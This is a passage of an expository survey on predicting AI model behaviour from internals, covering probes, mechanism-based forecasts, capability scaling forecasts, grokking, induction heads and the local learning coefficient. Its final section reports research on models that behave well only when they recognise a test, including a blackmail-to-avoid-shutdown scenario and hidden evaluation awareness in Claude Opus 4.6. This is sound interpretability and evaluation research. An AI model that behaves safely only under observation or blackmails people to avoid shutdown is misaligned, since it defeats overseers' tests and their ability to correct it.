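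In 59 of the 79 models, an attention head in the first three layers focused on the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences. Of these 59 models, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. The published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did the same, so knowing whether a model had such a head improved the forecast only modestly. Disabling the heads changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point.

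An attention pattern can reveal a rule without carrying it out, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. This counts against the claim that only a mechanism can predict behaviour. Mechanisms are still useful, because a developer couldn't remove the main-clause rule by disabling these heads. A correlation found in one group of networks may also fail to hold in networks trained differently, whereas knowing the mechanism might give some reason to expect the prediction to hold.

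Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, make the case for mechanisms. One of their tasks is the one about Anna and Tom that Sun and Toneva used, which a model can solve by working out whether the first or the second name appears only once. Their method has three steps:

1. On familiar sentences that the model completes correctly, they find the part of its activity that carries this information. If they have the right part, swapping it between two sentences changes the answers accordingly.
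2. They run the model on a new sentence and copy that part of its activity into several familiar sentences.
3. If the familiar sentences then produce the answers that the copied information implies, they forecast that the model will complete the new sentence correctly.

When the names came from another language, this method predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence and 0.607 for an ordinary probe. Across five tasks, each with two kinds of change, the method was best in 8 of 10 cases. It worked best on tasks with a clear step-by-step solution. Its advantage was smaller on general multiple-choice questions, where researchers only partly know the mechanism. On longer inputs in an instruction-following task, confidence scored higher than the method, 0.931 to 0.860.

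In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested the same approach on code. Two language models wrote programs and judged whether their own programs were correct. The researchers then tried to predict when those judgements were right, training each predictor on programs in one programming language and testing it on programs in another.

For Qwen3-Coder, an ordinary probe's score fell from 0.761 to 0.668 when the programming language changed. The score of a probe that read only the part of the model's activity that controls its verdict fell from 0.758 to 0.728, while the model's confidence stayed at about 0.64. The advantage came mainly from recognising problems on which the model's judgement was unreliable. When Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods scored only about 0.62.

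For the other model, gpt-oss, knowing the mechanism did not significantly improve prediction over an ordinary probe, though both predicted better than confidence, which scored 0.536. Confidence was probably a weak black-box forecast here because gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, and the experiment made it answer at once. Campos and colleagues also found layers of gpt-oss where swapping the chosen part of the activity produced the intended verdict over 90% of the time, but that part predicted correctness no better than randomly chosen parts of the same size. The reverse was true of Li's heads, which could predict behaviour without controlling it. In other layers of gpt-oss, swapping worked only 54% to 64% of the time but the prediction was better.

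### Why do probes fail on new data?

Most attempts to predict failures from internals use ordinary probes, which are much easier to build than an account of the mechanism. Many do well on data like their training data but fail on other data. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, rewording the sentences about names reduced one probe's AUROC from 0.822 to 0.444, worse than guessing. When Campos and colleagues trained predictors on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks, every predictor that used Qwen3-Coder's activity scored below 0.49, while confidence scored 0.552.

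*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a clue about the cause. Its probes for truth in a large Llama model scored above 0.95 on data like their training data, but a probe trained on one unusual form of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of truth, because it had learned something that usually gave the wrong answer there. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the model's activity did contain the information.

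A probe is a trained model, so it can be underspecified too. If every true statement in its training data is short, it may learn to detect length instead of truth. Broader training data help, but someone has to foresee which differences matter.

Probes often fail to transfer to new datasets, but some transfer better. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of factual errors on one dataset and tested it on others. Most of its scores were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector was given only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it was also given the answer.

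Weak comparisons can also make probes look more useful than they are. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe with a score of 0.881 can predict whether a model will write a correct program before it writes anything. The baseline, which used only prompt length, scored 0.657. This shows that the hidden states contain information beyond prompt length, but not that the probe predicts correctness better than the model's own uncertainty does.

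Probes often lose their advantage against stronger baselines. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict which physics problems would lead a model to take a shortcut. The probe did much better than several text-based methods, but it beat a simple measure of the model's uncertainty by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) likewise found that probes had no consistent advantage over confidence in six models that write code by a different method, diffusion.

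In a small pilot for *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, behavioural features gave much better forecasts on new data than a probe did. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened, was 0.104, while the probe's was 0.501. Lower is better, so the probe did worse than always answering "50%", which would score 0.25. Very confident forecasts that were right about half the time would produce a score like the probe's. The pilot used a single model with two billion weights, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

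### Markers instead of mechanisms

If probes are brittle and mechanisms are hard to find, broader measurements might predict failures better. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compare such measurements to cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease before anyone knew how the body processes it. They argue that AI researchers should likewise look for reliable warning signs without waiting until they can fully explain how networks work.

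Their markers describe the shape of a network's representations. In the last hidden layer of an image classifier, pictures of dogs form one cloud of points and pictures of cats form another. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads, weighted toward the images that matter for separating categories. The effective utility Ψ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how efficiently the network has compressed the clouds. It approaches 0 if every cloud collapses to a point.

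If there are P categories and R measures how widely each cloud spreads around its centre, the formula is

N = P · D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

N is the number of random viewing directions needed for an even chance of separating the clouds. With P = 10 and R = 1, a network with D = 10 and Ψ = 0.95 needs about 53 directions, while one with D = 8 and Ψ = 0.9 needs about 44. The second network is more compressed and separates the categories it was trained on more easily, but Chou and colleagues expect it to do worse on new ones. One plausible reason is that a network that represents all dogs in much the same way may lose the details that distinguish a poodle from a terrier.

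The researchers first trained networks of several architectures on ten categories of small images. All the networks scored between 88% and 95% on held-out images. To measure performance on new categories, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its representations. Lower D and Ψ were consistently associated with worse performance on the new categories, while ordinary test accuracy predicted it only weakly.

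Chou and colleagues then studied published image classifiers that come with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always do better on the standard ImageNet test. For 14 architectures in the published table, the markers clearly indicated which set to choose, and the researchers checked those choices on nine other image datasets. The choices were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). They report that choosing by ImageNet accuracy would be right only 37% of the time, a figure that appears to cover all 20 architectures they examined.

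The headline figure overstates the evidence that the markers can pick out individual good models, because they chose the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons, and the entire difference of seven comes from one architecture. However, nobody would have known beforehand that the older weights were usually better. The markers also did badly on the two largest vision transformers in the table, where they were right in 5 of 18 comparisons.

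The markers also work only under certain conditions. Untrained networks have a high dimension too, and they generalise poorly, so a developer can't simply aim for the highest value. On corrupted pictures of the original categories, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Medical biomarkers may likewise mean different things in different patients, and knowing the mechanism can help explain when a marker will mislead.

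### Robots in unfamiliar settings

In *Tri-Info*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect failures while a robot was still working. The robots' models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The detector tracks three quantities over a short stretch of time: how varied the actions are, how well each action predicts the next, and how closely the actions relate to changes in what the robot observes. If the robot freezes, the variety drops sharply. If it wanders, the variety rises, but each action predicts the next less well. If it carries on as though holding an object it failed to grasp, its actions no longer relate closely to the changes it observes.

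The same quantities can come from the model's internal activity or from information available outside it, which here means the executed actions and the robot's readings of its own position. Comparing the two is an unusually direct test of what the internal activity adds. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that the detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

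| Source for actions | Source for observations | Familiar setting | New model | Simulation to real robot | Average of the two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Internal | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.824 | 0.865 |
| Internal | External | 0.876 | 0.913 | 0.547 | 0.730 |
| External | Internal | 0.897 | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.761 |
| External | External | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.729 | 0.794 |

Using internal activity doesn't help in a familiar setting, but it raises the average from 0.794 to 0.865 under the two shifts. However, using it for only the actions or only the observations gave a lower average than using none. This makes it hard to see the gain as a steady benefit of more internal information, especially with only two shifts. The internal version also needs recordings from each new model to learn how to compress that model's activity, though it doesn't need failure labels.

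How a detector uses internals matters at least as much as whether it has them. Three rival detectors that learned directly from one model's internal activity fell to 0.50 when Yang and colleagues replaced that model with another. Those detectors depend on how one particular model arranges its activity, whereas variety and predictability mean much the same thing in any model. Adding measurements can also hurt. In familiar settings, a detector with eight such quantities did about as well as the one with three (0.87 against 0.88), but under shift it scored 0.74 while the three-quantity detector scored 0.87.

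### What should an interpretation have to prove?

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable (some experiment could prove them wrong), reproducible (repeated analyses and somewhat different inputs give the same finding) and predictive (they can be used to predict behaviour nobody has yet observed).

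The main example is a translation model that makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit this data equally well, and disabling the neuron on it can't distinguish them. But they give different predictions for a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

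Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods against these standards and find that none clearly meets all three. They rate attention patterns lowest, failing them on every standard, including prediction. The bracket experiment suggests that this is too harsh, at least for small networks, because attention patterns there did predict behaviour on unfamiliar strings. The experiment doesn't show whether they would do so in a large language model, and it would be hard to train hundreds of those to find out.

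*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* argues for judging methods only by how well they predict. It points out that doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully knowing how they work. It proposes a contest to compare forecasts from all methods, internal or behavioural, for increasingly difficult conditions and previously unseen models. The contest would compare forecasts fairly and expose many weak baselines. But it can score forecasts only of failures that someone already knows how to test for, so a method could win and still miss failures that nobody has thought of.

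Lee and colleagues suggest using internals to guide the choice of new tests, which partly avoids this problem. A researcher who had never considered the nesting rule might notice that a head singles out certain brackets, work out what those brackets have in common, and try the string `())(`. Even if the guess about the head were wrong, the test would quickly show which rule the network follows.

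## Can a model's internals foretell what it will be able to do?

Developers want to know what a new model will be able to do before they finish training it, or even before they start. They can test smaller and older models and extrapolate from the results. Such forecasts need only losses, scores and amounts of computation, so an internal measure is useful here if it predicts something these forecasts miss.

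### How good are forecasts that ignore the internals?

The loss is the easiest quantity to forecast, because it follows a power law over a wide range of model sizes. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth. But larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether models judge a decision by its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws among the open problems of deep learning theory, so forecasters have to fit these laws to past models and assume that they continue.

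Loss also predicts average ability fairly well. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared about 30 public models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as the models predicted text better.

Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 how to make forecasts without training any models. They collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models and found that a few underlying numbers explained most of the variation. Within a family of models, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, and families differed mainly in how much computation they needed to reach a given level. Accuracy on a harder task then followed an S-shaped curve. For example, if models at ability levels 1 and 2 solve 1.8% and 11.9% of a task's problems, the natural logarithms of their odds of success are −4 and −2. Extending the straight line through these points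 gives 0 and 2 at levels 3 and 4, or accuracies of 50% and 88%, so accuracy seems to jump even though the logarithm of the odds rises steadily. But the weaker models must solve at least a few problems, because a score of zero doesn't fix a point on the line.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, extrapolates a different quantity, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time that humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, the longest horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

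The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast they double. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time, for example if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

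Trends can also shift when developers change how they train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at submitting code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. So a forecaster has to predict training methods as well as extrapolate the trend.

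### Does the loss reveal which abilities will come?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's base models on held-out code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that laboratories should use this loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Under the proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each laboratory would commit not to cross certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

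According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7. Since the loss is an average of −ln q, we can convert these numbers back into typical probabilities for the right token:

e^(−0.91) = 40%, e^(−0.76) = 47%, e^(−0.69) = 50%

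A rise from 40% to 47% does not specifically suggest new mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The "transformative" forecast for 0.68 to 0.7 doesn't specify an ability that one could check either. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that the loss measures token prediction and not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it still tracks performance in practice.

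Even pretraining loss did not follow its earlier trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Someone who extended the earlier trend in January would have expected a year of progress at the new rate to take about seven years. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each doubling of model size removes the same fraction of a shrinking loss.

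The acceleration may have less dramatic explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep part is mostly catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 250 nats. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and another into 225, the loss per token is 1.00 with the first and 1.11 with the second, although the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a comparison that doesn't correct for this could hide some of the earlier progress. Measuring loss per character, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* does, avoids the problem.

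The more basic limit is that this loss describes a model before reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz says the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training. Kaplan still considers the loss useful for forecasting a model's strength right after pretraining.

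The reverse has also happened, with the loss recently breaking its trend while two indices of general capability stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which would explain the mismatch. For example, two models might predict the next token equally well, but only one might be able to work through a long problem and correct its own mistakes. This is a hypothesis, and METR describes the note proposing it as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

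### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the metric?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which appear in larger models but not smaller ones and could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps result from how researchers score the models. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model improved steadily, but the score alone would suggest a sudden breakthrough. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

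This explains many jumps but probably not all of them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds at each size. For one task, they trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful group.

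The table shows how this can look like a sudden ability. Suppose that successful runs score 80% and failed runs score zero.

| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Small | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| Medium | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| Large | 90% | 72% | 80% |

The average rises smoothly, but a laboratory that trains one model of each size would probably see a jump from 0% to 80% between the second and third sizes, even though the smallest model could already learn the skill. In the addition experiments, the first successful runs appeared abruptly, at three layers or two attention heads per layer, but a majority of runs succeeded only at larger sizes. One-layer models added numbers of familiar length perfectly but never managed longer ones, however wide the models were.

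Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single digit of the answer, and the two groups remained. So the metric did not create the jump here, and a smoother one would not have let anyone predict a particular run's result from its size.

They also tested language models, but less directly, because training 80 from scratch would cost too much. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, using 80 different seeds, and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero, while the others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the copies reached that level. A model with 1.5 billion weights succeeded consistently with 10% questions.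 The groups differed mainly in their ability to answer in the required format, so the results are weaker evidence about deeper abilities. Real pretraining runs may also vary less or more than copies with two reset layers.

A forecaster can handle this by predicting a probability of success as well as a score. That requires several runs at each size, which developers can afford only for small models. Another black-box method is to fine-tune small models on the task. Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that this makes the jump appear at a smaller size, and used it to predict the jump for models trained with up to four times as much computation. But once a large training run is under way, its developers want to know about that particular run, and the model's internals might help with that.

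### Grokking and hidden progress

The best-known argument for internal forecasts comes from grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. In grokking, a small network learns its training examples perfectly but does badly on test examples. Further training has no apparent effect for a long time, and then test accuracy rises to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues studied this in 2023 in a one-layer transformer that learned addition with remainders, for p = 113, from 30% of the possible questions. They worked out that the finished network used the circle method described earlier, with five circles. This let them split its output into a part that came from those circles and a part that came from everything else, including memorised answers. They defined two measures:

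- Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the part from the five circles. It shows how well the general method works by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when that part is removed. It shows how well the network would do on them by memory alone.

Suppose an unseen question has only two possible answers, and the circles favour the right one by 3 while the memorised part favours the wrong one by 5. The network answers wrongly, with a loss of ln(1 + e²) = 2.13, so a test of its answers would not show the progress the circles represent. The restricted loss is only ln(1 + e⁻³) = 0.05, because the circles alone would give the right answer.

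The measures changed as follows during training, where an epoch is one pass through the training examples.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network was therefore developing the general method for thousands of epochs before its test results improved. The sudden improvement came when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with that method.

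Nanda and colleagues found the five circles by analysing the finished network and only then went back to its earlier checkpoints, so their result was not a forecast. Training from another random seed may produce different circles. Someone watching a new run could check whether any circles were growing stronger, but only if they already suspected that circles mattered. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

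### Induction heads

A similar example comes from language models rather than artificial arithmetic. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that transformers develop "induction heads", attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, the head finds the earlier A and makes the model more likely to predict B next. This is the same two-step lookup that lets a transformer copy text.

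Olsson and colleagues linked these heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has read earlier in the same text. They measured it by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. The induction heads formed during a short period early in training, in which this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Models with one layer, which cannot perform the two steps, showed no such rise. When they altered the architecture so that one layer could perform both steps, one-layer models showed it too. In small models, disabling the heads also reduced in-context learning. For their larger models, up to 13 billion weights, the evidence was mostly that the two changes coincided.

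*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects this with the evidence about seeds. The study used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, each size trained from ten seeds and saved at 154 points during training. In one task, the model was given a series of numbers that then began to repeat, and it had to continue the repetition. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did, but at different times.

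For each run, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. They imposed the later checkpoint's attention patterns on the earlier one, leaving its weights unchanged. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads was enough to recover most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint thus already had the rest of the mechanism and lacked only the right attention patterns. The same was true when the task was to complete a pattern or to work out which of two people received something.

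A simpler task suggests why the wait can be long. A transformer read 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each depending on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model found the right inputs for another output bit. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned almost at once. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16, but about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32. This may be why models could learn patterns that depended on very few or nearly all of the input bits, while patterns that depended on an intermediate number became unlearnable with 32 bits.

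The attention patterns are hard to use for forecasting because, in these experiments, they appeared together with the skill. Watching them would confirm the jump but give little warning of it. The patching test shows that a model is nearly ready, but it needs patterns from a checkpoint that already has the skill. However, a continuous black-box metric, the probability of the right answer, also gave little warning because it stayed very low until the jump.

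### The local learning coefficient

An internal measure would be more useful if it didn't require someone to know the mechanism first. The leading candidate is the local learning coefficient, written λ, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that treats models whose weights are partly redundant. It measures how quickly the room around a solution shrinks as we demand a lower loss. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's, then for small ε

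V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number that matters less. Barez and colleagues explain that a large λ means few nearby settings do equally well, so the solution is more complex.

With one weight and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the volume by a factor of 100 for w² but only 10 for w⁴. If there are two weights and the loss is (w₁w₂)², either weight can take any value as long as the other is zero. λ is then 1/2, the same as for a single weight with loss w², because the data constrain only one of the two weights at a time.

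The coefficient λ has an advantage over simpler measures of flatness. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights, as described earlier, can change how steep the loss is in each direction without changing the network's function. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, including this rescaling.

*Patterning* (2026) explains why λ might help predict what a network learns: among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the smallest λ. More generally, after n examples it favours the solution with the lowest value of

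nL + λ ln n

Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, and a better one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 50. Bayesian learning favors the crude solution up to about 43,000 examples and the better one after that. In principle, this calculation can predict a sudden change even when the amount of data grows smoothly. But it requires knowing both solutions in advance, and gradient descent is not exactly Bayesian learning, although Mingard and colleagues found that the two often reach the same functions.

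Nobody can calculate λ directly for a large network, so researchers estimate it. They make many small random changes to the weights, keeping the network near its solution, and multiply the average rise in loss by n/ln n, where n is the number of examples. With a million examples and an average rise of 0.01, the estimate is about 724.

In small transformers, changes in λ during training mark separate stages of learning. Hoogland and colleagues found stages in a two-layer language model that matched when it learned word pairs, then longer phrases, and later formed induction heads. The heads that label each token with the one before it formed a stage earlier than the induction heads that depend on them, and a forecaster could use this kind of order.

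Work on larger models is less advanced. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that researchers have applied λ and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which grades answers for reinforcement learning. It also identifies three gaps in that work. The researchers had no independently known mechanism to check the results against, and no standard for how far the random changes may move the weights. Nobody had separated λ from the Fisher information either, an older and simpler measure of how much each weight matters. If the Fisher information gave the same warnings, λ would add little to a forecast.

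### Has an internal measure forecast a new ability in advance?

None of the studies described here used an internal measure to forecast a new ability of a frontier model. They studied models with at most 13 billion weights, and the researchers already knew which skill they were looking for. Someone may have made such a forecast in work not discussed here, or privately, since laboratories don't publish everything they measure. The public proposals by Pachocki and Kaplan concern the loss, which can be measured without looking inside the model.

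A convincing forecast would name a skill, and the range of training steps in which it should appear, before any test detected it. The forecast would also have to be more accurate than black-box methods applied to the same training run, such as tracking the loss or the probability of the right answer, or fine-tuning an early checkpoint. Grokking suggests that an internal measure could meet this standard for a familiar skill whose parts are known. For example, a developer who knew that a harmful skill depended on two kinds of attention head could watch for the first kind to form.

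New abilities are harder to predict because restricted loss and patching both require a network that already has the skill, and no such network exists before the first model acquires it. Sometimes a smaller model will have the ability because of a lucky random seed, as the experiments of Zhao and colleagues suggest, and researchers could study the mechanism there before training the larger model. The local learning coefficient, λ, doesn't require an example, but a change in it shows only that the network is reorganising, not which ability it is learning.

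## When do a model's outputs fail to show why it acts?

Forecasts of ability predict what a model will do, but auditors also want to know why, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can have the same record as one that always behaves well. The purest case is the pair of networks mentioned earlier, one with feedback and one without, whose outputs match at a chosen delay.

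### Two networks with identical outputs

*The price of knowing how a network computes* builds such a pair from units that are either on or off. The first network has four units, each of which switches on if an odd number of the other three are on. The second is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. In both, the input is the starting state of unit 1, and the output is the state of one unit two updates later.

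In the chain, the output is a copy of a copy of the input. The output of the first network also follows the input, but less obviously. After one update, units 2, 3 and 4 each depend on unit 1 and on two of the others. Unit 1 then combines all three, so its own starting state enters the calculation three times and every other starting state enters twice. States that enter an even number of times cancel, leaving only the input.

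The units also make mistakes. If a unit is right with probability p, its "fidelity" is 2p − 1, and the fidelities of the units involved multiply. The units of the first network are right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time, and the copying units of the chain 69.7% of the time:

0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155

0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155

Both outputs therefore match the input 57.8% of the time. Someone who sets the starting states and reads the output after two updates could not tell which network produced it, even after a million trials.

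We can tell the two networks apart by recording one unit after the first update. In the chain, unit 2 depends only on the input, but in the other network it depends on three units. Even if the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, each trial provides about 0.17 nats of evidence on average. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so it takes about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

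The paper turns this arithmetic into a general rule. Suppose we want to establish a claim about a mechanism and accept a probability α of being wrong. Some other mechanisms would make the claim false, and one of them is the hardest to tell apart from the true one. If D is the average evidence per trial against that rival in the best experiment we can run, we need at least

ln(1/α) / D

trials on average. If D is zero, no amount of data is enough.

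Looking inside doesn't always make D positive. The paper shows this with integrated information, φ, which measures roughly how much of its influence on itself a system would lose if cut into parts. (One theory identifies φ with consciousness.) The first network above has a φ of 0.28 bits and the chain has zero. If a researcher records only three of four units for a single update, the fourth unit's reliability doesn't affect the data, and networks whose φ differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical recordings. With two unrecorded units, the researcher can recover only the product of their fidelities, even from long recordings, so 0.4 and 0.8 look the same as 0.5 and 0.64. Setting one of the hidden units by hand would distinguish these cases, but that requires access to the unit.

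Trained language models show a similar but less tidy pattern. Ten training runs of one small Pythia model, which differed only in their seed, all got 91% to 99% of the sentences about Anna and Tom right. In each run, the researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer. A set qualified if copying its outputs from another sentence made the model give that sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. Two runs needed one head, four needed two and three needed three, while the smallest set found in the last run had five. Such findings are easy to get wrong. Researchers who estimate success from 100 prompts, a common practice, would accept 38% of claims that fall just short of the threshold.

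### What if a model recognises the test?

An auditor who cared only about safety could ignore internal differences between two models if they behaved identically on every possible input, but tests cover few inputs. Suppose one model never deletes a user's files without permission, while another refrains only when a situation looks like a test. If the second model recognises every test, both get a perfect score.

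Recent Claude models do sometimes write that a scenario looks artificial. To find out how often they represent this without writing it, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to translate internal activity into ordinary text. Their method uses three copies of a model:

1. The first copy reads a text, and the researchers record its activity at one token in one layer.
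2. The second copy receives this activity in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The third copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activity.

If h is the original activity, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activity over many texts, the score is

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

The second copy learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, and the third learns by ordinary gradient descent. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

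The descriptions could score well without being true or even readable, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised them for drifting too far. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning.

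Another experiment tested whether the descriptions capture anything the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. When they added enough of it, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and often ended on "mouse" or "house", although this worked only about half the time.

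The descriptions also helped explain a real fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote a word of it, as though the user's "real" language were in question. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

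### Awareness that the model doesn't write down

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested by taking 50 random tokens from each response and counting the response as aware if the description of any of those tokens indicated a test. In one scenario, the model could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, but didn't. Its written reasoning expressed no suspicion that this was a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

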